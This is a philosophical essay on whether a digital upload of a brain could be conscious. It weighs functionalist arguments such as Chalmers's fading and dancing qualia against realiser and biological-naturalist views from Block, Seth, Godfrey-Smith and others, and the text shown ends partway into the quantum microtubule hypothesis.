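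Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove most of this uncertainty. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* describes the same general result. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that researchers have also fitted whole-brain models of the worm to both its anatomy and recordings of its activity. These results are encouraging for efforts to model a brain without measuring every cell's properties. However, the most detailed scans require a dead brain, so the recordings would have to be made while the person was still alive.

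### Mice and humans

The largest combined map of wiring and activity in a mammal comes from MICrONS, a project that recorded tens of thousands of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the connections in the same tissue. The sample was about a cubic millimetre, roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about the same size, or about a millionth of the whole. It came from a patient during surgery, and there are no matching recordings of its neurons' activity.

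Simulations can be much larger than these maps because their builders fill in most of the connections from averages. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They gave the neurons detailed electrical properties but based the connections on general statistics about mouse brains, not on any one mouse. A group led from Fudan University had already simulated 86 billion much simpler neurons, about as many as a human brain contains. They used brain scans to estimate how strongly regions were connected, then compared the simulation with changes in blood oxygen measured in a human volunteer. Brain scanners can't detect individual synapses, so the group could not copy the connections between a person's individual neurons.

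These projects show that computers can already run very large networks of simplified neurons. They are much weaker evidence about what an upload could omit, because nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, let alone recordings of every neuron, to compare them with.

### What the models' scores measure

Researchers judged these models by voltages, spikes, blood oxygen or movement, none of which tests for consciousness. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that an emulation should be scored on whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living animal's, including when the animal isn't performing a task. This would be a much better test than watching a simulated fly walk, because pre-trained controllers couldn't hide the brain model's mistakes. But a model could pass it and still lack experience if experience depends on something besides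 the pattern of firing.

Andregg nevertheless told The Verge, in an interview that TechYes reproduces, that he and his collaborators think the simulated fly is "conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste. The fly does respond to virtual sugar, but a short script could do the same. The claim that it sees is weaker still, because its visual activity barely affected its behaviour. Even a perfect match with a living fly would not show that the simulation is conscious, since living flies may not be conscious.

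## Does consciousness depend on what brain parts do or on what they are?

Suppose a model reproduced a living brain's activity spike for spike. Functionalists would expect it to be conscious, because they hold that consciousness depends on what the brain's parts do. Others think consciousness may also depend on how the parts do it, or on what they are made of. The best-known argument for functionalism is based on a thought experiment about what would happen to someone's experience if engineers replaced their neurons with chips, one at a time.

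### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), a philosopher who studies animal minds, credits the argument to Zenon Pylyshyn and David Chalmers. Pylyshyn used it in 1980 against John Searle, who denied that a computer could understand anything just by running a program. Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing the neurons of a person who kept talking. If Searle was right, the person would keep speaking exactly as before but eventually stop meaning anything by the words.

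Chalmers's version, in which each chip responds just as its neuron did, concerns experience. If other cells or smaller parts of neurons matter, the engineers replace those in the same way. Somebody who said at the start that they were conscious will still say so when only chips are left. Chalmers considers three things that could have happened to their experience in the meantime:

1. It disappeared suddenly when one particular part was replaced.
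2. It faded gradually.
3. It stayed the same throughout.

If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron among billions would take a person from full consciousness to none. But the engineers could replace that neuron in ten or more smaller steps. The experience would then either fade over those steps, which is the second possibility, or disappear at one of them, which the engineers could divide again. A sceptic who still insists on a sudden disappearance has to say that everything the person feels depends on one tiny piece of one cell.

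Nature has sharp thresholds, such as the temperature at which water turns to ice. But a great deal changes at once when water freezes, because its molecules settle into a new arrangement. In the thought experiment, the rest of the brain carries on exactly as it would have anyway. This makes a sudden disappearance of consciousness hard to believe, though it doesn't rule it out.

Gradual fading would have stranger results. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white, or might have lost all experience of sound. Yet they would still praise the colours of a sunset and, as far as anybody could tell, believe that they saw them. Chalmers thinks it is implausible that someone who is not ill or confused, and who reasons as well as ever, could be completely wrong about what they are experiencing. He concludes that the person's experience most likely stays the same throughout.

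In his 1995 paper, Chalmers called the second possibility "fading qualia" and used it to argue against absent qualia. If a chip copy of a brain could feel nothing, there should be intermediate brains with faded experience, and he thinks such brains are very unlikely to be possible.

### A switch between red and blue

Chalmers meant the fading argument to show that the chip brain has experience, and his second argument, "dancing qualia", to show that it has the same kind of experience as the original.

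Suppose a person sees red when looking at a ripe tomato, and a chip copy of their brain sees blue. Engineers could turn the first brain into the second in ten steps, replacing a tenth of the neurons with chips each time. Some step must then shift the colour at least a tenth of the way from red to blue, which is easily enough for a person to notice.

The two brains on either side of that step are the same except that one has neurons where the other has a circuit of chips. The engineers could install this circuit in the first brain, next to the neurons it duplicates, and keep it in the same state as those neurons. They could then add a switch that connects either the neurons or the circuit to the rest of the brain.

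When somebody flips the switch, the tomato changes colour for the person looking at it. Flipping it back and forth makes the two colours "dance" before the person's eyes. But the neurons and the chips have the same effects on everything else in the brain, so the person doesn't pause, frown or mention a change, even if they are staring at the tomato and waiting for one. Chalmers thinks this is too implausible to accept, so he concludes that the chip copy would see red.

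If both arguments work, consciousness is what Chalmers calls an organisational invariant, meaning that any two systems with the same detailed pattern of cause and effect have the same kind of experience. Being a computer is an organisational invariant, since a simulated computer is a computer, but wetness isn't, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

### Could experience change without anybody noticing?

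Both arguments depend on the assumption that a large change in experience would affect what the person believes about it. Not everyone accepts this assumption. *On Chalmers' "principle of organizational invariance"* claims that the principle might well be true but that the two thought experiments do nothing to support it.

One reason for doubt is that the engineers chose chips that would make the person say and do the same things, whatever happened to the person's experience. The person would claim to see red even if they no longer experienced it, so the claim is little evidence that they do.

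Chalmers could reply that he is asking how likely it is that a healthy mind could be so wrong about itself, not using the reports as evidence. Some people blinded by damage to the visual parts of the brain do insist that they can see, a condition known as Anton's syndrome. Chalmers answered in 1995 that such beliefs come from impaired reasoning, and that the person with the chips has no such impairment.

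This seems a fair description of the patients, but it doesn't settle the question. Healthy people are usually right about their experiences because something in the brain connects the experience to the belief. If experience depends on neurons, the engineers have broken that connection and installed parts that produce the belief anyway. We have never met anybody in this situation, so our sense of what is plausible may be unreliable here.

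The dancing colours also seem less absurd when we consider memory. To notice that a tomato has changed from red to blue, somebody has to compare how it looks now with how it looked before. But if the chips change how colours look, they might also change how remembered colours look. The person would then see a blue tomato and remember it as blue, so they wouldn't notice a change. This reply is weaker if the switch flips while the person is watching, because seeing something change doesn't seem to require recalling a stored memory of it.

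Searle suggested another possibility in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). The person might realise with horror that they were going blind, but hear their own voice calmly describing what was in front of them. This is hard to accept if thoughts depend on brain activity. The remaining neurons receive their usual signals and fire as they always would have, so it is unclear what could produce the horrified thought.

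Some people may experience colours differently from everybody else without knowing it. Ned Block described the case on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape in 2026, crediting it to the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin. Telling red from green depends mainly on two types of cone cell in the eye, each with its own pigment. One genetic variant puts the first pigment in both types of cone, and another puts the second in both. Either variant alone causes red-green colour blindness. Somebody with both would have the two pigments swapped, so they could tell red from green but might see red where others see green. Block says that such people almost certainly exist, though nobody has identified one, and that the claim that their experience is swapped depends on assumptions we can't currently test.

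If he is right, two people can behave in much the same way and have different experiences. But this wouldn't refute Chalmers, because the swapped pigments would change the signals reaching the brain. The two people's brains would be in different states when they looked at a tomato, so a functionalist would expect their experiences to differ. The case is a problem only for somebody who thinks that behaviour alone determines experience.

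Chalmers also has a simpler argument for functionalism. We don't know how silicon could produce experience, but we don't know how neurons do it either, and he knows of no difference in principle that would explain why only neurons could. He therefore thinks we should assume by default that both can. One weakness is that we know neurons are involved in at least one kind of conscious system, even though we can't explain how, and we know nothing comparable about silicon.

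The two thought experiments make functionalism more attractive, since anyone who rejects it has to accept that a clear-headed person could be badly wrong about their own experience. But they don't prove functionalism, and only about a third of respondents to a large 2020 survey of philosophers accepted it, according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*.

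### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

Fine-grained functionalists agree with Chalmers that only function matters, but they doubt that his chip could exist. Butlin and Lappas (2025) attribute this view to Godfrey-Smith in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* and summarise it as the claim that material matters in practice, even if not in principle.

Godfrey-Smith is particularly interested in electrical rhythms. Besides firing spikes, neurons have voltages that rise and fall more gently, and the combined activity of many cells forms patterns that spread across large parts of the brain. He thinks these patterns may explain some of what experience is like. They come from charged particles moving across membranes, so they depend on the chemistry of the cells. He argues in *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* that artificial hardware is unlikely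 to reproduce them. He says an artificial system would need different hardware from today's computers even to be as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly.

Rosa Cao argues more broadly that a neuron does much more than receive and send spikes. The several jobs of ATP are one example. Some neurons also release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and affects nearby cells and blood vessels. An active neuron changes the concentration of potassium in the fluid around it, which makes its neighbours more or less likely to fire, and it produces a weak electric field. A chip that only received and sent spikes would do none of this.

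Small chemical differences can greatly change what a material can do. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, imagine a perfect duplicate of a human with silicon in place of carbon. The duplicate would exhale sand, because silicon dioxide is a solid, while carbon dioxide is a gas that we can breathe out.

Chalmers assumes that the chips could match the neurons, and acknowledges that this assumption is substantive. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that consciousness could be an organisational invariant even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar cells to have the right organisation. In that case, an upload would not be conscious even if Chalmers were right about what consciousness depends on.

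The obvious reply is to ask which of a neuron's effects the chip must duplicate. Every neuron has weight and slightly warms the cells around it, but nobody thinks a chip must weigh the same. So a fine-grained functionalist needs to show that a particular effect changes what the rest of the brain does in a way that matters for consciousness.

Some of the effects that make a neuron hard to replace matter only because its neighbours are also alive. A single chip among living cells might have to release nitric oxide, because its neighbours respond to the gas. Once chips have replaced the neighbours too, a signal that represents the amount of gas could do the same job. The blood vessels would no longer need the gas either, because chips don't need blood.

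The electrical rhythms are a harder case. If they matter because they change when neurons fire, a builder could calculate those changes and include them in the upload. But they might contribute to experience directly. In a brain, electrical activity in one place acts directly on the activity next to it, whereas a digital computer only updates numbers that represent it. Godfrey-Smith could say that the computer therefore lacks part of the brain's functional organisation. Chalmers could answer that the numbers have the same organisation as long as each one depends on the others in the right way. They would then agree that consciousness depends on function but disagree about whether the computer has the right function.

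Chalmers's argument also assumes that the chips match the neurons perfectly, and no real chip would. An exact match may not be necessary, because a person's own neurons behave a little differently from one day to the next. If each chip stayed within that range, fading experience would be almost as strange as in the original thought experiment. But engineers could only check the effects they thought to measure, so the chips might still lack an effect that mattered.

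### Ned Block's case for the realiser

Ned Block has long doubted functionalism. In their *Introduction* to a book about his work, Pautz and Stoljar quote an early thought experiment of his in which a billion people in China communicate by radio and satellite and together control an artificial body. For an hour, the whole system is functionally equivalent to a human being. Block thought there was at least an initial reason to doubt that it had any experiences.

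Many people have this doubt, but it isn't strong evidence. A brain is also a huge collection of parts, none of which understands what the whole is doing. If we were small enough to walk between the neurons and watch them exchange chemicals, we might also doubt that a brain had experiences.

Block makes a more careful case in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026). He asks whether consciousness depends only on a computational role or also on the realiser, the thing that carries out that role. An AND gate, a basic component of computers, illustrates the difference. It has two inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

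You can build an AND gate by putting two switches one after the other on the same wire. Each input sends current through its own electromagnet, which pulls one of the switches shut, so current flows along the wire only when both magnets are on. You can also build one by putting two valves one after the other in a water pipe. Each input opens one valve, and water comes out only when both are open. The two gates do the same computation, but only the first uses magnetism, which would move the needle of a compass held beside it.

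Block calls mechanisms like these "subcomputational" because they carry out the computation but a description of the computation leaves them out. An engineer who cared only about the computation could replace the electrical gate with the water gate. If the electrical gate's magnetism mattered for some other reason, the replacement would lose something important even though the outputs would be the same. Block suggests that consciousness might likewise depend on the brain's subcomputational mechanisms.

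The same physical device can also do different computations, as Campero and colleagues illustrate. Suppose a gate outputs 5 volts only when both of its inputs are 5 volts. If 5 volts stands for 1, it is an AND gate. If 5 volts stands for 0, the output is 1 whenever either input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Functionalists therefore have good reason to define a role by its causes and effects, as Chalmers does, because these don't depend on how people label the voltages.

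On the Mindscape podcast, Block contrasted consciousness with reasoning. A machine that does the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but a machine could do the computations that correspond to water freezing without producing any ice. Chalmers also distinguishes properties that an accurate simulation preserves from properties that it doesn't. He thinks such a simulation would preserve consciousness, while Block thinks we don't know whether it would.

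Block told Carroll that he thinks the mechanisms matter for consciousness, not the substance, and that neurons might work with different ions from the ones ours use. He doesn't claim that consciousness requires carbon or any other particular material. He also said that he has no strong evidence for a biological requirement and finds it only as plausible as computational functionalism.

Block's main candidate is the electrochemical signalling he stressed in his 2022 remark about sentience. He finds some support for this in evolution. Comb jellies probably belong to the first branch to split off from all other animals, and Block says their nervous systems work almost entirely by electricity. But every animal he thinks could plausibly be conscious, from insects to mammals, uses electrochemical signalling.

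This is weak evidence, because all those animals inherited electrochemical signalling from the same distant ancestors. We would see the same pattern if that signalling were a frozen accident. Chemical synapses may also have helped animals to learn and behave in more complicated ways, in which case they would matter because of what they do. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) reports that Block considers both learning and the ability of one neuron to inhibit another, but he acknowledges that electrical synapses can inhibit neurons too.

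The same post repeats the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question about Block's article: where is the mechanism? Block looks for one, but he can't yet explain why turning an electrical signal into a chemical one would help produce experience. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* adds that a physical difference between a brain and a simulation doesn't by itself show that biology is necessary, because the two might still perform similar functions. Both objections are reasonable, though functionalists also can't explain why performing the right function would produce experience.

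A further objection is that every realiser has a role of its own. The electromagnet's role is to close a switch when current flows, and a spring-loaded motor could do that instead. The same is true of the parts of a neuron. Block might then only be saying that the important roles are at a lower level than most functionalists think, which would make him a fine-grained functionalist. According to the post, he answers that if we keep going to lower levels, we eventually reach something that isn't computational, unless the universe itself consists of information. This seems plausible, but it doesn't show that we have to go that low to explain consciousness.

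### What each view allows an upload to leave out

Block and Cao could both reject the same upload for different reasons. Suppose that engineers somehow made an artificial neuron that did everything a real one does, but by different means. Cao's objection would no longer apply. But Block, as Pelczar describes his view, thinks that biology contributes something that isn't functional, so he could still doubt that the new neuron supported consciousness.

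Cao can accept the uploading argument's premise that consciousness depends on the jobs the brain's features do, but she doubts its premise that an upload would do all of those jobs. Block doubts that doing those jobs is enough for consciousness. Better engineering might eventually overcome Cao's objection, but it could overcome Block's only if it reproduced the right mechanisms.

If a builder replaced the neurotransmitter glutamate with another chemical and adjusted the receptors so that every signal stayed the same, Chalmers would expect the person's experience to stay the same too. Cao could agree if the new chemical also had glutamate's other important effects. Block might well agree, since the brain would still turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back. So someone can think that what brain parts are matters a great deal to consciousness and still regard the use of glutamate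 as an accident of evolution that makes no difference to it.

Chalmers, Cao and Block would disagree about replacing all the neurotransmitters with numbers in a computer. Chalmers would accept this if the numbers preserved the pattern of causes. Cao would doubt that they did. Block would say that even if they did, the upload might have lost a mechanism that consciousness needs.

On a role view, a builder can remove an accidental detail if something else takes over its role, or if consciousness doesn't need that role. The second condition could let a builder leave out a great deal. Pelczar defends a view on which only the brain's inputs and outputs matter. He discusses a body controlled by an enormous set of spreadsheets that list the right response to every possible pattern of sensory signals. On his view, this system would have the same mind as the person it replaced, although its internal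 organisation would be nothing like a brain's.

Pelczar supports part of this view with a version of the dancing qualia argument. Most functionalists would not go that far. Chalmers can say that the chips preserve the person's beliefs because they preserve the processes inside the brain that produce them, and that the spreadsheets have no such processes. If a dancing qualia argument also worked for spreadsheets, some people would trust the original argument less.

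Realiser views vary in strictness. If human experience depends on electrochemical signals, some other mechanism might still produce a different kind of experience, so an upload might feel something, but not what the original felt. Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* argues that many supposed links between biology and consciousness tell us little about whether AI could be conscious. The claim he considers most important is that nothing in our world can have experiences without having biological states. Only a claim this strong would rule out all experience in an upload with no biological parts.

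On any realiser view, consciousness depends on what brain parts are, so it could depend on a detail that makes no difference to behaviour. Knowing that the detail arose by evolutionary accident would therefore not help a builder decide whether to leave it out.

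## Is being alive a detail that an upload could do without?

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Cells get this energy through metabolism, the chemistry by which living things break down food, build their parts and repair them. An upload would run on electricity and have no cells to repair. Metabolism therefore looks like a support system that a builder could leave out, just as someone can copy a program to a new computer without copying the old one's power supply.

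Some philosophers and neuroscientists think this is a mistake, because they believe that only living things can be conscious. Life could matter to consciousness in three ways:

1. Being alive is necessary in itself, so nothing lifeless could be conscious, whatever went on inside it.
2. Life is the origin of the processes behind consciousness, but those processes could now run in something lifeless.
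3. Life is a practical means to those processes, because living tissue can carry them out and other materials can't yet, or can't do it as well.

Only the claim that life is necessary in itself would rule out an upload that reproduced the right processes by other means.

### From blood pressure to feelings

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth argues in detail that consciousness occurs only in living things, though not in all of them. He starts with predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts the signals from the senses and uses any errors to correct its predictions. On this theory, someone who sees a cup experiences their brain's best guess about what caused the signals from their eyes.

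The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to control the body rather than to learn about it. For example, blood pressure has to rise briefly when a person stands up, or they might faint. If the brain predicts a higher pressure than it detects, it can remove the error by raising the pressure. Seth thinks emotions and moods come from these predictions. This would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas the things we see have shapes and positions.

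So far, the argument suggests that life is the origin of experience, but it doesn't show that an upload must be alive, because a program can also predict and adjust a blood pressure. Seth therefore adds that neurons have to keep themselves alive too. He cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which suggests that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals from their own metabolism. The same spike could then both send a signal and protect the neuron. A model without these chemicals might miss some spikes, but a builder could include the chemicals' concentration as a number, as with ATP.

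Seth also appeals to autopoiesis, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for a system's continual production of its own parts. A cell makes its own proteins and membranes, whereas a car factory doesn't make the parts of the factory. Seth concludes that we can't separate what an autopoietic system does from what it is. That is true of self-production, but a cell does other things too. To show that consciousness is inseparable from self-production, Seth needs to connect the two more closely.

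### Two kinds of free energy

Seth finds this connection in the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Suppose an animal's model of the world gives a sensory signal s the probability p(s). The signal's surprise is −ln p(s), so a signal with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. An animal usually can't calculate this directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the signal. It can instead reduce a quantity called variational free energy:

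F = −ln p(s) + D

Here D measures how far the animal's current guess about the cause is from the best guess its model allows. D is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise. The animal can reduce F by improving its guess, or by acting so that the signals it receives are less surprising. According to the free energy principle, living things stay alive by reducing F. States that would surprise them, such as a body temperature of 43°C, would often kill them.

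Metabolism involves free energy in an older sense, the energy available to do physical work. Seth suggests that the two kinds of free energy might be, in some physical sense, the same thing. Seeing a cup and running the chemistry of a single cell would then be parts of one continuous process, and copying the seeing without the chemistry would break up that process. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute what the equivalence means.

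There are good reasons to doubt it. Physicists measure the older kind of free energy in joules, whereas F is a number calculated from probabilities. Engineers train some image-generating programs by minimising F on ordinary computers, and those programs have no metabolism. Seth cites a physical limit that does connect information with energy: erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. But this limit applies to computers as well as cells, so it can't explain why only cells could be conscious.

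Even some biological naturalists reject this part of the argument. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, criticises the ambitious claim that everything an animal does serves to make its sensory signals less surprising. A male funnel-web spider spends most of his life ambushing prey from a predictable den, but no female will come to him there, so he has to go out into a much less predictable world to mate. Natural selection favours the spiders that take this risk.

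Seth answered a similar objection in his book *Being You* by saying that living things must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping things the same. He also cites corals, which release their eggs and sperm into the sea. The timing determines whether these meet those of other corals, but a coral never finds out whether they did. The benefit of good timing therefore can't be that it makes the coral's later signals more predictable.

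These examples are compatible with Seth's account of perception, since animals might still see by predicting. But if prediction is only one of the things some brains do, it no longer connects perception to the metabolism of every cell. Another commentary, *Steam-engine naturalism*, objects to Seth's use of these ideas to reject artificial consciousness.

Seth leans towards the view that living material is necessary in itself for consciousness, though he allows that somebody might redescribe the material's important properties as very fine-grained functions. He says his case may be wrong in its details or altogether. The case seems to give reasonable support to the idea that consciousness originated in the regulation of living bodies, but much weaker support to the idea that it can't exist without them.

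### Metabolism in a molecular storm

Godfrey-Smith's own argument linking life to mind, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), is based on metabolism and doesn't depend on prediction. Metabolism takes place among molecules a few millionths of a millimetre across, which the surrounding water constantly jostles. Cells make use of this jostling, which biophysicists sometimes call a molecular storm. For example, one protein that carries supplies along nerve fibres moves partly through random jostling, and uses ATP to make forward steps more likely than backward ones. Computer engineers, by contrast, try to stop random motion from affecting the result of a computation.

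Even bacteria can sense chemicals and swim towards food, and these abilities are closely connected to their metabolism. Godfrey-Smith traces a path from such simple abilities to animals that may have experiences. He sees this history as a further reason to doubt that a chip could do everything a living neuron does.

Godfrey-Smith is a fine-grained functionalist, so in his argument life gave rise to the processes behind consciousness and is a practical means to them, but is not necessary in itself. Campero and colleagues distinguish the claim that consciousness needs the biological complexity of a living system from the claim that it needs to be part of a living system, whatever its organisation. Godfrey-Smith's argument supports only the first claim.

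The molecular storm is therefore a problem for an upload only if it has effects that the upload fails to reproduce. The storm makes ion channels open and close at random, which can change when a neuron fires. But a random number generator could stand in for this noise and other molecular fluctuations. The upload would still contain no jostling molecules, but this would matter only if consciousness depended on the jostling itself.

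### Processes tied to their hardware

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022. An ordinary program is immortal in the sense that it can run on a new computer when the old one wears out. Engineers make this possible by ensuring that chips follow instructions in exactly the same way, but this precision uses a lot of energy. Hinton proposed saving energy with cheaper devices that each learn to work with their own quirks. One device's settings would be useless in another, so what it had learned would be lost when it broke.

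Seth argues that brains use too little energy to be carrying out immortal computations. If they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal, meaning inseparable from the tissue that carries them out.

This is a good reason to expect that copying a brain will be difficult, but a process that depends on its hardware can still be possible on other hardware. Suppose a synapse multiplies its input by w × k, where w is its learned strength and k is a quirk of the cell. If w is 4 and k is 0.5, the synapse doubles its input. If a builder copies only w to an artificial synapse with a k of 1, the copy will quadruple its input. But a builder who also measures the original's k can set the new w to 2, and the artificial synapse will double its input as the original did.

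A real brain may have too many quirks to measure. If so, living tissue would be a practical way to get the right process, and perhaps the only way for a long time. Hinton suggested that engineers could transfer a mortal device's abilities by training a new device to give the same answers. This would preserve behaviour but not necessarily the internal process, so it would be a poor way to make an upload.

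Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, goes further and argues that consciousness is itself a mortal computation. He takes three features of mortal computation from a 2023 paper by Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston, and finds them in consciousness too:

- Mortal computation needs a constant flow of energy, and the brain uses much less energy in deep anaesthesia or a coma.
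- Its settings are particular to one device, and every experience belongs to a particular subject.
- It declines as its hardware wears out, and consciousness declines in degenerative disease and death.

These similarities are fairly weak evidence. Neurons use much of their energy for signalling, so a functionalist would also expect an anaesthetised brain, which signals less, to use less energy. Digital computers need a constant flow of energy and wear out too. If a digital upload had experiences, they could also belong to a particular subject.

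Living brains constantly replace their own molecules. Wang argues that replacing neurons with chips would be different, because a brain maintains itself, whereas engineers would replace its parts from outside. But surgeons have transplanted neurons into people with Parkinson's disease, and these patients remained conscious. This suggests that replacement from outside isn't in itself a threat to consciousness, though it doesn't show that chips would work, since the transplants were small and the new cells were alive.

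Wang concludes that an upload would either have no consciousness or be a new conscious subject rather than the original person. He therefore leaves room for a conscious artificial system. Its hardware might not have to be alive, but it would have to be mortal and to use energy, adapt and decay in the right way.

### Does a mind need a particular kind of energy?

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that minds depend on the material they are made of, because real information processing takes energy, and the supply and use of energy depend on materials. He thought this undermined several claims that assume minds are independent of their material, including the claim that people could transfer their minds to computers.

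His premises are true, but they show only that a mind needs some suitable material and some source of energy. Flight also takes energy, but aeroplanes get it from kerosene rather than from food, as birds do.

The argument is stronger as a point about energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of spiking neurons would need 10^18 operations per second. A supercomputer that fast uses roughly 20 million watts, as much as a million brains. Their estimate for a model that includes ion channels was 10,000 times higher. At the same efficiency, that model would need 200 gigawatts, several times the average electricity demand of the United Kingdom.

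Animals have to find enough food to power their brains, so evolution could never have produced a brain that used as much energy as an upload. An upload's owners would only have to pay for its electricity, and more efficient chips would lower the bill. Living tissue is therefore an extremely practical way to produce a mind, but the argument from energy gives no reason to think that an upload with enough electricity would feel nothing.

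### Giving an upload needs of its own

If consciousness began with the regulation of a body, a builder could give the upload a simulated body to regulate. When the simulated body ran short of sugar, the simulated brain would receive the signals that normally go with hunger. The upload might need a simulated body even if Seth is wrong, because a human brain might not work normally without signals from a body.

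The neuroscientist Mark Solms thinks that functions basic to life are crucial for consciousness, but that a machine could have them. As Butlin and Lappas explain, he believes a conscious machine would have to maintain itself, predict its environment, and have several needs that it couldn't reduce to one another. For example, an animal that is both thirsty and exhausted can't relieve its thirst by sleeping, so it has to put one need ahead of the other. Solms thinks that a system that prioritizes its needs flexibly must register them as different in quality. He expects that engineers could build such a machine and that it would be conscious, so he sees life as the origin of the important processes but not as a requirement for consciousness.

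Seth could object that simulated needs aren't real ones. If the upload's simulated blood sugar fell to zero, nothing would happen to the computer, whereas living things have something to lose. A builder could change this by making the program delete itself if the simulated body died. But suppose two uploads run identically for a year, and only one has the deletion rule. It is hard to believe that only the upload with the rule has experiences, when the rule has not yet affected anything inside it. If needs matter to consciousness, it is probably because of the processes they cause, which a simulation could include.

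Seth's best answer is that a deletion rule is nothing like a cell's constant work of rebuilding itself. Computer models of that work are nearly as old as the idea of autopoiesis. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe described a program in which a catalyst on a grid turned simple particles into links. The links formed a membrane around the catalyst, and new links could replace those that decayed. The computer running the program made none of its own parts, even though the simulated cell made its own membrane.

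Some robots come closer. In 2010 researchers in Bristol reported on EcoBot-III, which took in food, got electricity from it and expelled the waste, though living microbes inside the robot did the digesting. In 2025 a team at Columbia University described robots that were made of bars and could attach more bars to themselves, but people had to manufacture the bars. Seth accepts that robots could really need energy and repair, but he doesn't think this would make them autopoietic.

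Even a computer that rebuilt itself might not satisfy Seth, because on his account perception and metabolism are parts of one process. If the chips in a data centre repaired themselves while an upload ran on them, the repairs would have nothing to do with the upload's thoughts. The upload's own processing would have to help keep its hardware going, as a neuron's spikes may help to keep it healthy.

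Whether consciousness needs a living body is also a separate question from whether it needs living cells. Patients in intensive care can be awake while machines breathe for them and clean their blood, so a person can be conscious without fully regulating their own body. But their neurons are still alive. Seth mentions laboratory-grown clusters of human neurons, called cerebral organoids, as a test case for whether living tissue could be conscious without a body.

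### Which property of life makes the difference?

Many of the properties that Seth discusses may be unique to living things only for now. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, notes that engineers already use predictive processing in AI, that some neuromorphic chips change continuously over time, and that Hinton had industrial uses in mind for mortal computation. This creates a dilemma for biological naturalists. If they choose a particular property, engineers may soon build a machine that has it. If they keep switching to whichever property machines still lack, their theory only describes the current gap between machines and living things.

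Seth could answer that a machine with the right properties would count as alive, since he doesn't think life has to be carbon-based. But the more machines he counts as alive, the fewer uploads he excludes by requiring that a conscious system be alive.

Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the view that no formal description captures what makes organisms capable of a given experience. Engineers generally need a formal description of what they build, so on this view an upload's design could not make it conscious. The definition avoids the dilemma and would block uploading completely, but it gives no reason to believe that a formal description of this capacity is impossible.

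Biologists can also make things that are hard to classify as either organisms or machines. Michael Levin's group has assembled "xenobots" from frog cells. The cells organise themselves and behave very differently than they would in a frog. Seth takes xenobots as a sign of how much living matter can do, though he admits they have no direct connection to consciousness yet. The commentary *Diverse Intelligence* argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that we can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

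Being alive is a real difference between brains and computers, but brains are also wet, and few people think wetness matters. Biological naturalists therefore still have the burden of proof that Schwitzgebel assigns them in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*. Seth answers that life helps to explain what experience is like, including why emotions feel good or bad. This is the right kind of answer, but the explanation relies on regulating a body, which a machine could also do, rather than on the metabolism of cells.

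Research on anaesthetics might provide evidence of a closer connection. Seth cites the biochemist Nick Lane, who proposes that mitochondria generate electrical fields that contribute to consciousness, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting this process. Mice with certain mitochondrial defects do lose consciousness at unusually low doses of some anaesthetics. But the common anaesthetic propofol works largely by strengthening inhibitory signals between neurons, and a mutation in one of the receptors for those signals makes mice much less sensitive to the drug.

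The mitochondrial defects might also act through signalling, because neurons that are short of energy can't keep up their normal activity. Lane's proposal would have much better evidence if a drug removed consciousness by changing metabolism but left the signals between neurons unchanged. No known anaesthetic seems to do this.

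## Does any essential detail rule out classical hardware?

Even if consciousness needs something besides the right program, classical hardware might be able to supply it. Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to digital consciousness by how much they would rule out. They treat six as claims that a digital computer could never be conscious. The rest either reject functionalism without excluding digital hardware or suggest only that the engineering would be very hard.

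A detail rules out classical hardware only if consciousness depends on it and classical hardware can't provide it. A detail might rule out digital computers but not neuromorphic chips.

### Quantum effects in microtubules

In the 1990s the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that consciousness arises in microtubules, the tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and move supplies around. A quantum system can be in a superposition, which combines several possible states, until it "collapses" into one of them. Penrose thinks that gravity causes this collapse after a time of about:

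t ≈ ħ / E

Here ħ is a physical constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the states. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that proteins in the microtubules of many neurons share a superposition, and that its collapse produces a moment of experience. For the superposition to last 25 milliseconds, about one cycle of a fast brain rhythm, E must be about 4 × 10^-33 joules.

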